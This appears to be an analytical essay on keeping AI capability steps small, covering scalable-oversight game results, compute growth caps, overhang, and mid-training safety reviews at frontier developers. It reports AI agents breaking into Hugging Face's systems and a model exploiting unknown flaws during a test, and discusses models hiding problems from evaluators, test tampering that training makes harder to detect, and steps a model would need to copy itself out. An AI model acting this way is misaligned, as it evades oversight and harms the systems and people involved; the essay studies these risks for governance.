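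"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" rated each model's general ability, its skill as an overseer and its skill as an opponent on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning. It then used these ratings to calculate the chance of successfully overseeing an opponent 400 points above the overseer in general ability, using the best number of intermediate steps. The chance was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and it fell further for larger gaps. Debate's higher figure doesn't show better oversight, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

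These numbers are rough. The models' general ability ranged only from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so no two models that played each other were 400 points apart. The models also played only single rounds, so Engels and colleagues calculated the results for several steps by assuming that each round is independent and that every round has to succeed.

Still, the calculation is useful for thinking about step size. In its simplest version, overseers and opponents improve equally fast as general ability rises. Let G be the total gap, n the number of equal steps, and A the overseer's advantage against an opponent of equal general ability. Then

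chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))]^n

Smaller steps make each round easier for the overseer, but they also add rounds. For a total gap of 800 points, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | 1 step of 800 | 2 steps of 400 | 4 steps of 200 | 8 steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
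| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

Extra steps lower the chance of getting through every step safely unless the overseer has an advantage over an equally capable opponent. When it does, a few steps are much better than one, but eight are slightly worse than four. Even in games that overwhelmingly favour the overseer, the best step size in this model is about 174 points, and smaller steps lower the chance of success.

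The best number of steps also depends on whether overseers or their opponents gain more from general ability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the overseers improved faster, so more steps were better for larger gaps. In Backdoor Code, the opponents improved faster, and two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, while a single step was best beyond it.

The model leaves out repairs, which are the main reason for taking small steps. A developer that notices a failed round can retrain the AI model and try again, so its chances should be better than those in the table. But staged oversight is still mostly a research topic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier developer using such methods in production.

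### Whether repairs carry over

A fix that works on one model can fail on a much larger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find better ways of training a strong model with a weak supervisor. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the performance gap between weak and ideal supervision. Nine agents closed 97% of it within five days, for about $18,000. But the strong model had only 4 billion parameters. When the researchers adapted one of the agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training, the score rose by half a point, within the noise. The researchers suspect they hadn't drawn out the model's own judgments well enough.

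Repairs have held up better when the step between models was smaller. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and exploiting a flawed measure of success. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This roughly fits the argument for small steps, although the two studies tested different kinds of repair and neither deliberately varied the step size.

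Chen and colleagues also give some reason to think that repairs could become faster. Their agents overtook the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers after about six hours on average, though the researchers had no chance to refine their ideas. But all ten faults had public benchmarks, so somebody had already noticed them. In the larger-model tests, Chen and colleagues ran the whole repair again on the new model. Only the recipe carried over, so the developer still needs time to apply it at every step.

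A repair can also fail because of what the developer does next. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined training, done between pre-training and post-training, that tries to give a model good motivations. It found that small amounts of conflicting data later on could override what the model had learned. The main experiments used one simple setting, mostly with a single run each, but the problem doesn't depend on how much more capable the next model is. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, found that resistance to harmful requests got worse and then better across generations of Google's Gemma models, though with three runs per model this is only suggestive.

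A new model can therefore be only slightly more capable than the last one but differ from it greatly in other ways. A new architecture or a different mix of training data may undo old repairs even if benchmark scores barely change. A developer that wants its repairs to last has to limit those changes as well, or repeat its safety tests after each one.

### Small steps across dangerous thresholds

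The best-known objection is that a small step can still take a model past a dangerous point. Many harmful tasks, such as breaking into a well-defended network, consist of a long series of stages that all have to succeed. Suppose there are 50 stages, each equally hard and independent of the others:

| Success rate at each stage | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| 92% | 1.5% |
| 96% | 13% |
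| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 78% |

A model that goes from 96% to 99% on a test of single stages gains only three points. But it now completes the whole task in most attempts, while its predecessor did so in about one in eight. A limit based on the single-stage test would allow this step.

Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most convincing argument against continuity. They note that some level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once, and that asking a model to reason in writing before it answers started to help only above a certain model size. They still expect thresholds to matter little, because other technologies have thresholds too and sudden leaps in overall progress are rare. This argument is reasonable for general capability, but it is less reassuring about a particular attack, where the danger depends on whether this model can carry it out.

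Small steps help here if testers measure the right thing. In the table, the failure rate at each stage halves from one row to the next. A developer that takes these steps one at a time sees the success rate for the whole task rise from 1.5% to 13% and then 36%, while one that cuts the failure rate eightfold in a single step goes straight from 1.5% to 61%. Testers who measure the stages separately can also estimate in advance where the dangerous region begins.

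But the estimate is useful only if the developer stops there. For a harm that needs to happen only once, a 13% success rate is already far too high, and an attacker can try several times. Small steps therefore also need a ceiling, or safeguards in place before the model gets near the threshold.

### Abilities that combine

Several abilities may also be dangerous together even if none is dangerous alone. To copy itself out of a developer's computers, for example, a model might need to steal credentials, move a very large file unnoticed, rent other machines and keep them running. If a model manages each of the first three 95% of the time but can keep the machines running only 5% of the time, it succeeds at the whole task about 4% of the time. If the next model improves only at keeping the machines running, to 50%, it succeeds about 43% of the time, although its average score across the four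 abilities has risen by just over 11 points.

Shah and colleagues accept a jump in a narrow ability because they expect the lack of other abilities to hold the model back. They are right as long as those other abilities are missing. Once only one is missing, a jump in that ability removes the last limit. A long delay before the last ability arrives gives researchers time to study the others, but it also gives the others time to become very reliable.

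Testers can deal with part of this by measuring each ability separately and watching the weakest one most closely. A developer could then allow larger steps in abilities that are already strong and only very small steps in the one that still limits the model. But the developer would need to know which abilities the harmful task requires, and there may be a way to do the task that nobody has thought of. The problem is especially hard to manage when the last missing ability is AI research, because a model that acquires it can help improve all the others.

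### Problems that a model hides

The argument for smaller steps assumes that testers can see a problem while it is still mild. But a model may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. If a model can hide a problem at every step, taking more steps only produces more test results that wrongly suggest the models are safe.

The usual reply is that models' first attempts at concealment should also be clumsy, so between models that don't try to deceive anyone and models that deceive well, there should be some that try and get caught. Small steps make it more likely that developers will encounter one. Engels and colleagues found mildly encouraging evidence in Backdoor Code. More capable models produced more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to detect. However, the researchers had told the models to insert them,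 and the strongest model tested is now far behind the frontier.

After catching a clumsy attempt, a developer may try to train the behaviour away, but Shah and colleagues warn that training against a monitor may teach a model to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. This could happen through selection alone, if training removes clumsy attempts faster than careful ones. Suppose a model tampers with tests in 100 out of every 1,000 tasks, clumsily in 99 and carefully in one, and each round of training removes 90% of the clumsy tampering but only 10% of the careful kind. After three rounds, fewer than one case per 1,000 tasks remains, and nearly nine-tenths of the remaining tampering is careful. The developer has removed most of the tampering, but its own tests are now badly suited to finding the rest. With smaller steps, it would go through more of these rounds before reaching the same level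 of capability.

Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some monitors out of training, so that the model never learns to satisfy them. Shah and colleagues also want a second line of defence that treats the model as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and constant monitoring. These controls don't depend on the model being honest, but they have to hold against each new, more capable model. It is easier for engineers to judge whether the controls will hold if the next model is only slightly more capable than the current one, which they have already tried and failed to get past them.

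## Limits on how fast training compute may grow

A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so the most concrete proposals for smaller steps limit compute. They take two forms. A ratio limit restricts a developer's next run to a multiple of the compute used in its last one, such as three times as much. A growth cap sets the maximum compute anyone may use in a single run, and raises it by a fixed percentage each year.

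The cap and the ratio limit restrict different developers. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ operations and a newcomer's largest run so far used 10²⁴. Under the cap alone, the newcomer could increase its compute 100-fold in a single run, while a threefold ratio limit would require five runs to reach the cap. The cap matters more for a developer at the frontier, because a ratio limit without a minimum time between runs lets it triple its compute as often as it can finish a run.

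A ratio limit is also fairly cheap to get around if any finished run can serve as the new baseline. A developer that wants a ninefold step can first train a stopgap model with three times the compute of the last one. That run costs a third as much as the one it really wants, and nobody has to learn anything from it. Requiring a full round of tests before a run counts as a baseline would close this gap. (Anthropic's old fourfold trigger called for tests too, but it didn't forbid any step.)

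### The 0.2 OOMs target

Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, proposed the best-known growth cap. Humanity would keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050. That is a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, so a tenfold increase takes five years. At fourfold growth a year, it takes about 20 months. The largest run allowed in year Y is

maximum operations = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022))

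Nardo modelled the target on the 2°C climate goal and gave neither a justification nor a policy for reaching it, so that people with different reasons and methods could agree on the number. The formula starts from 2022, when the largest training runs used about 10²⁴ operations. If it started on the day of an agreement, developers would gain by prolonging the negotiations and increasing their training compute in the meantime.

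By this formula, OpenAI should have released GPT-4 in March 2029 instead of March 2023. The cap for 2026 is 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 80 times the 2026 cap. The cap would not reach that size until mid-2035. Anyone who wanted to slow growth to 0.2 OOMs a year today without outlawing existing models would have to pick a new starting point.

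Nardo suggested applying the target to a model's "effective training footprint", which includes the compute of any model it was built from. If a new algorithm cuts the compute needed for a given result by some factor, the footprint goes up by the same factor. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, if the footprint may grow only 1.6-fold a year, the actual compute of the largest run has to shrink by more than half every year.

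### Rolling thresholds

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* combines a growth cap with a fixed calendar for all frontier companies:

1. Each company registers a plan that describes how it expects its model to behave and when it would halt the run.
2. On 1 January, the regulator raises the size limit and training begins.
3. The regulator treats all models that arrive by 30 June as if they had arrived together, and tests them over the next six months.
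4. On 31 December, models that pass go on sale. Researchers then have a year to study them and write tests for the next size.

If no model passes, the regulator postpones the next increase. Models two or three generations old need no approval. The plan does not specify how much the limit should rise each year.

The calendar is meant to remove the reward for rushing, since a model finished in February goes on sale on the same day as one finished in June. Companies would still rush in late June, because late models go to the back of the queue. The calendar also lets the regulator compare similar models side by side, and lets companies point out faults in rivals' models that they have already fixed in their own.

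One suggested change is to raise the limit a little every week or month. On its own, this would bring back some of the pressure to hurry, because a model would start to look outdated soon after its training run began. A fixed waiting time between the start of training and release would remove most of that pressure without requiring a common calendar. But models would then arrive one at a time and in different sizes, so the regulator could no longer compare them side by side.

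Tests are more likely to stay valid if the limit rises continuously than if it rises once a year. Suppose the limit triples each year, and training and testing take six months each. On the yearly calendar, tests written for the last approved models have to work on models three times as large. With a continuously rising limit, a model entering testing is only about 1.7 times as large as the newest approved one, because their training runs started six months apart. If the aim is to keep steps small, I expect this to matter more than side-by-side comparison.

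Both versions limit only compute. The proposal's author would trust a regulator to count compute and run tests agreed in advance, but not to recognise an important new algorithm. A reader objected that a company waiting at the threshold might find a method 10 to 100 times as efficient and use the resulting model internally without submitting it for approval.

### Compute overhang

Another objection applies to any limit that rises more slowly than hardware improves. Under such a limit, unused capacity to train larger models (a "compute overhang") builds up, and anyone who breaks the limit or waits for it to end can take a very large step.

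Whether Nardo's target would create one depends on what people count as hardware progress. The figures here, except Nardo's, come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

| What grows | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 5.8 years |
| Nardo's cap | 1.58-fold | 5 years |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
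| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5-fold | 17 months |

A developer with a constant budget would stay just under the cap and build up no overhang. But companies buy more chips every year, and the gap between the cap and total chip sales would widen about tenfold in five years. The gap between the cap and the compute developers would otherwise have used would widen even faster. Fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by 125 in three years, while the cap allows a factor of 4. If the cap then ended, a developer that could return to the old trend at once would increase its training compute 31-fold in one step.

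AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses two simple models to consider whether developers could really catch up after a limit ends. In the first, progress returns to where it would have been without the limit. In the second, it only resumes at its old pace, so the lost time is never made up. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and there are several reasons to expect it to be closer to the second. A training run of 10²⁸ operations goes better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Stronger models also bring in revenue, investors, staff and data, and speed up research, so an industry held back for three years would have less of all of these.

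The overhang does no harm, however large it gets, if the limit is stable and nobody can evade it. It becomes dangerous if the limit ends suddenly, for instance because a court strikes it down or a government panics about a foreign rival and drops it. AI Impacts therefore suggests a ceiling that rises gradually rather than one that expires.

There is little historical evidence that technological progress fully catches up after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by rapid growth back to the old trend. The search found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which made little progress between 1939 and 1963 while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put jet engines into cars, the record rose very quickly for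 two years but didn't quite reach the old trend. In the comments, a reader suggested another example, the naval treaties between the world wars, which held back warship building until the United States built a huge fleet in a few years. The author replied that the tonnage data were unreliable and that navies grow mainly because of the international situation.

One proposed explanation for the lack of examples is that a ban reduces demand for the key input, so the input improves more slowly too. This is less convincing for AI, because a limit on training runs would still let companies buy chips for serving customers, and they could later train models on many of those chips. There is also already a lot of AI compute that frontier developers don't use. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025,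 and the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half.

That slack is central to Gloor's (2023) reply, in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, to people who oppose compute limits because they want developers to use up the available capacity now, so that growth is slower when AI becomes truly dangerous. Gloor distinguishes a ramp-up phase, when developers are still increasing what they spend on each run, from a later phase when spending has reached its maximum and only cheaper hardware allows larger runs. The argument for using up capacity works only if transformative AI arrives in the later phase. If it arrives during the ramp-up, faster growth now mostly brings the dangerous period closer and still leaves plenty of room to scale when it comes. Epoch AI reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, so the ramp-up is continuing.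 Gloor adds that slowing down too late could be irreversible, while slowing down too early might still turn out fine.

A sudden catch-up might even reduce risk under some assumptions. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, splits the danger into a part that accumulates each month a model of a given ability exists and a part that comes with each gain in capability. A developer that pauses while its compute keeps growing spends longer at one level, but then passes through the later levels faster:

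change in risk = danger added while waiting − danger avoided by passing later levels faster

In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A 12-month pause at the very start lowers that chance by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises it. The numbers are illustrative, and the result assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous however quickly it happens. Gan notes that if faster gains are more dangerous, rapid catch-up after a pause could add risk. People who want small steps usually believe that faster gains are more dangerous, so Gan's result should not reassure them much.

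An overhang also helps anyone who breaks an agreement in secret. In a second scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader paused. If both countries pause for two years while their stocks of chips keep growing, the trailing country would then need less than six months to catch up.

### What a compute limit misses

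GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods for reasoning, which let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. As a rough illustration, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the new post-training could match a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train. No ratio limit would have restricted GPT-5, although it beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including programming and search.

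Post-training can also grow a great deal while barely changing the total. If it makes up 1% of a model's training compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%, and a developer limited to threefold growth still has nearly all of its allowance left. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the large pre-training run, partly because remeasuring a model after every change would be impractical, and under that rule the increase would not count at all.

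Better algorithms are a bigger gap in limits on training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training compute grew 1.6-fold a year, effective compute would still grow about 5-fold to 95-fold.

A compute limit could slow algorithmic progress too, since researchers need compute to try out their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues build a model on this assumption. In it, the growth rate of time horizons (the length of task that AI can complete) is proportional to a sum:

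growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

If compute for training and compute for experiments both grow half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. But a limit on the largest training run slows only the growth of training compute. Suppose training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and algorithmic progress adds another 0.54 (a 3.5-fold gain), for a total of 1.24. If the limit cuts growth in training compute to 0.2, the total falls to 0.74, and time horizons still grow about 60% as fast as before.

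Even that may overstate how well the limit would work. The model assumes that compute, rather than researchers' work, constrains algorithmic progress. That assumption becomes less plausible as AI does more of the research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a company benefit from a large training run that somebody else paid for. A company that is far behind could use it to make its next model much more capable than its last, with very little compute of its own. Nardo's footprint counts the model a developer starts from, but it has no rule for a teacher that only supplies training data. Adding the teacher's compute would be hard, because text written by AI is now all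 over the internet and a developer may not know which model produced it.

A limit on each run also leaves developers free to do many runs. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest data centre of December 2025 could do more than 20 such runs in a month. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. A developer could use this capacity to train dozens of specialist models and combine them into one system, or to run experiments that make the next permitted run much better. Nardo's footprint counts the parts of a combined system but not experiments. This is one reason some proposals cap a company's total research compute instead.

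### The case against compute as a target

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) is the best-known case against using compute in regulation. By then, the European Union had set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the White House one of 10²⁶. Hooker found no justification for either number and called such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Smaller models were regularly outperforming much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker wanted thresholds that adjust automatically to the models released each year, and an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

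Later work mostly agrees about the weaknesses. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the shift towards reasoning at run time threatens rules based on the scale of pre-training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing compute thresholds and finds that none covers the compute a model uses at run time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong.

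On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to algorithms. He also said that a threshold of 10²⁶ had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026.

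A few days earlier, David Sacks had objected that that lower figure is about 100 times below the compute of leading models and would burden smaller companies (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). McCandlish's disclosure undermines the first objection, at least for Anthropic. The second is fair for a threshold that applies to every developer, but less so for one that applies only to large companies.

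The disclosure also suggests that international limits would be harder to enforce. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that some plans would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors are watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If 10²⁶ operations or fewer are enough to train a frontier model, some unmonitored clusters may already be large enough, or may be soon. A reply noted that "most" is consistent with the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, having used more.

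Hooker was criticising fixed thresholds that trigger extra scrutiny. A growth cap isn't fixed, but it rises while the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ operations today and the cap is 10²⁵, rising 1.6-fold a year. Without better algorithms, developers could reach the dangerous level in about ten years. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, developers could reach it in about three.

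A regulator could correct for this roughly as economists correct for inflation, by tracking a basket of benchmarks and lowering the next compute limit whenever scores rise faster than intended. This would account for better algorithms, post-training and distillation without measuring each one separately. But it would react one model too late, because the regulator would learn that a step was too large only after a developer had taken it.

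## Testing models part-way through training

During training, a developer saves many copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. The developer can pause at a checkpoint, test it for dangerous abilities and then decide whether to continue. These tests can reveal a large increase in capability while it is still happening, whereas a limit on training compute relies on the plan for a run and a benchmark score comes only after the model exists. Testing makes the increase smaller only if the developer is willing to stop training.

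Developers describe these reviews in their safety frameworks, published policies on when they test models and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all started by triggering a review whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew by a fixed multiple, but none of them does this today.

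### The steps of a review

Under the rules Anthropic followed from May 2025 to February 2026, for example, a review began with a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model met that standard if its effective compute had risen 4-fold or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Otherwise, it needed no further tests. Small steps still added up, because the comparison was with the last fully tested model. Three 1.6-fold increases in effective compute make a 4.1-fold increase, so the third would have triggered further tests.

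A finished commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, which hides what it can do, so Anthropic tested versions without that safety training. It also assumed that an attacker might steal the model and improve it, so the testers had to try the fine-tuning, scaffolds and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could afford. This effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation. The testers also informally forecast how much better the model would do by the next round of tests.

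Anthropic aimed to finish all this, including the decision, within about a month. The testers wrote a report arguing that the model was far enough below each dangerous threshold, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether they agreed. Before deploying the model, the two had to share the report with the board of directors and an outside trust. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an internal advisory group made recommendations, the company's leaders decided, and the board could overrule them. The leaders could also decide without the advisory group. At both companies, the people who made the first decision also had commercial reasons to continue.

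If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as if it were above. It would then strengthen its safeguards and test for the next threshold up. If the safeguards weren't ready, it could use temporary measures, such as blocking some answers or keeping the model on an isolated network. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw or delete the model. It also promised to pause training any other model that had become as capable as the one it couldn't yet secure.

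In 2023, OpenAI had a simpler scale that rated each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model rated medium or below, and continue developing one rated high or below. If a model was rated critical, the only further development allowed was work to make it safer.

### Reviews at every 2-fold, 4-fold or 6-fold rise

OpenAI planned to test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or someone had made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic (2023) chose a 4-fold rise in the first version of its policy. Google DeepMind chose a 6-fold rise for its first framework, in May 2024. The number of intervals in a given rise is

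intervals = log(total rise) / log(trigger)

For a model with 100 times the effective compute of its predecessor, this gives 6.6, 3.3 and 2.6 intervals. The finished model needs a review even though the last interval is incomplete, so the developer would carry out 7, 4 or 3 reviews.

Suppose training pauses for a month during each review. At Anthropic's old estimate of 35-fold growth a year, a 100-fold rise takes about 15.5 months without reviews.

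| Developer and year | Trigger | Reviews in a 100-fold rise | Added delay | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | 2-fold | 7 | 7 months | 22.5 months |
| Anthropic (2023) | 4-fold | 4 | 4 months | 19.5 months |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | 6-fold | 3 | 3 months | 18.5 months |

Frequent reviews would therefore slow a developer down considerably, even though none of these rules directly limits the rate of progress. The delay could be smaller in practice, because researchers would keep finding better methods while the training run was paused.

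Most new models are now steps of much less than 100-fold. At the same growth rate, a developer that finishes a model every four months takes steps of about 3.3-fold. A 2-fold trigger would go off once during each model's training, but a 4-fold or 6-fold trigger would not go off until the developer was already training the next model.

A fixed multiple also spaces reviews the same way before and after the new model overtakes the last one. Suppose a run uses the same methods as the last one, at constant speed, with three times the compute. For the first third of the run, the new model is weaker than the last one, so a review would mostly repeat old results. After that, it is more capable than anything the developer has tested before, so it would make sense to test rarely during the first third and more often afterwards. With a review at every 25% rise in compute from that point, the developer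 would do five reviews by the end of the run, including one of the finished model. Anthropic considered a related change in 2023, when it wrote that more dangerous models might need tests at every 2-fold rise.

### Anthropic's safety buffer

A model can cross a dangerous threshold between two reviews. Anthropic's first policy addressed this with a safety buffer. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning below the level of ability it considered dangerous, and aimed for a 6-fold gap in effective compute between the two levels.

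The size of the buffer follows from the interval between reviews. In the worst case, a model is just below the warning level at one review, so the test doesn't go off. By the next review its effective compute is four times higher, which puts it at 4/6, or two thirds, of the dangerous level. It can then grow another 1.5-fold before it becomes dangerous. At 35-fold growth a year, that takes about six weeks, which is enough for a one-month review while training continues. More generally,

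buffer needed = interval between reviews × growth during a review × factor by which the tests underestimate the model

With perfect tests, the developer needs a 6-fold buffer (4 × 1.5 × 1). If the tests miss abilities equivalent to a 5-fold increase in compute, the developer needs a 30-fold buffer (4 × 1.5 × 5). A factor of 5 is the low end of the estimates Heim and Koessler cite for what post-training can add.

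Growth within a single run can also be much faster than the yearly average. A 100-day run that uses 100 times the last model's compute at a constant rate reaches the 4-fold trigger on day 4. If training continues during a 30-day review, the run will have used 34 times the last model's compute by day 34, which is 8.5 times what it had used at the trigger. A 6-fold buffer wouldn't cover this, so the developer would have to pause training for its early reviews.

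In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the buffer, along with a rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation. Testers instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, allowing for likely improvements in post-training. Anthropic explained that such specific methods can become outdated, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be. I find the second reason weak, because not knowing how large a buffer is needed is usually a reason to choose a larger one.

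In the same update, Anthropic changed its time-based trigger from three months of accumulated post-training improvements to six, because the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and over developing better methods. This reason is more convincing, since if a full review takes a month, a three-month schedule occupies the testers for a third of the year. But post-training has since become a main source of new abilities, and six months is now long enough for a developer to release several models.

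A footnote in version 2.2 of the policy (May 2025) comes closest to a limit on the capability step. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the default 4-fold increase in effective compute until stronger safeguards were ready. With a 2-fold limit, for example, the next model could have at most twice the effective compute of the one just tested. But the officer did not have to set a limit. The footnote also depended on testers being able to tell that a model was only just below the threshold, although Anthropic had said a few months earlier that evaluation wasn't precise enough to set a buffer.

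Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave up its promise to pause on its own, because of what competitors might do in the meantime. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis whenever it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It does not define the phrase with a number. (A similar duty covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks.)

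Both promises apply only to models already in use, inside or outside the company, so these rules no longer require Anthropic to test a model halfway through training, though it still can. Losing that requirement matters more than losing the number, because effective compute covered only pre-training and outsiders could not check Anthropic's calculation.

### What replaced the multiples elsewhere

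OpenAI dropped its 2-fold trigger in April 2025, but the change log in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not include this among its twelve key changes. The company did say that new reasoning methods could unlock abilities with less training than before, and that it needed tests that could keep up with its more frequent releases. It now runs automated tests before each major deployment and adds slower investigations by experts when the results warrant them. It tests a checkpoint during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could cause severe harm before release.

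The new arrangement suits small, frequent releases better than the old one did, because each new frontier model gets tested however little compute it took to train. It is weaker for a single large step in capability, because OpenAI has to test an unfinished model only if it predicts that the model might be dangerous. The models that most need a mid-training test are those that turn out more capable than anyone predicted.

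Google DeepMind has also moved to judging each model individually. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it externally. For later versions, it examines various checkpoints after each round of post-training, looking at general benchmarks and the model's size and origin. If a version has important new abilities that could undermine the earlier safety argument, the company does another full assessment before releasing it.

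Google DeepMind still uses a safety buffer but doesn't give its size as a number. The company sets "alert thresholds" below each dangerous capability level, so that a model should trigger an alert before it could reach that level between two assessments. It may lower the thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up. But a bad result doesn't necessarily stop training. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, the company requires safeguards on the model's use only before external release, and whether development continues depends on how well the company protects the model from theft.

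OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, alongside a new document for legal requirements, including the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code, published in 2025, commits signatories to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market and to lighter evaluations throughout its life, including during development. Companies define and justify the trigger points for these lighter evaluations themselves. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute or a stage of development, so a company may use a 2-fold or 4-fold rule, but the Code doesn't require one.

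### Astra's review in August 2026

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest recent case of a worrying test result before release. In early August 2026, a few days of tests on the model showed large gains in programming and hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

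OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, such as using isolated test environments and constant monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of its hacking ability.

The 2025 framework went further. Once a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI was to halt its development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI had not ruled out that Astra was at that level, but it did not formally rate the model as Critical until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra came out two days later, 27 days after the first warning. The review gave OpenAI time to strengthen its safeguards, but the company still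 released a model it had rated a level above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A separate set of pauses shows that a developer can interrupt a large training run and restart it. OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted a large frontier run on 28 August under new security requirements.

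The break-in also shows that tests can be dangerous. Each review of a dangerous ability gives the model another chance to use it, so more frequent reviews require better isolation. Astra's own tests carried a similar risk. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in its training data, so it made a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had known about.

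### Weak elicitation and half-trained models

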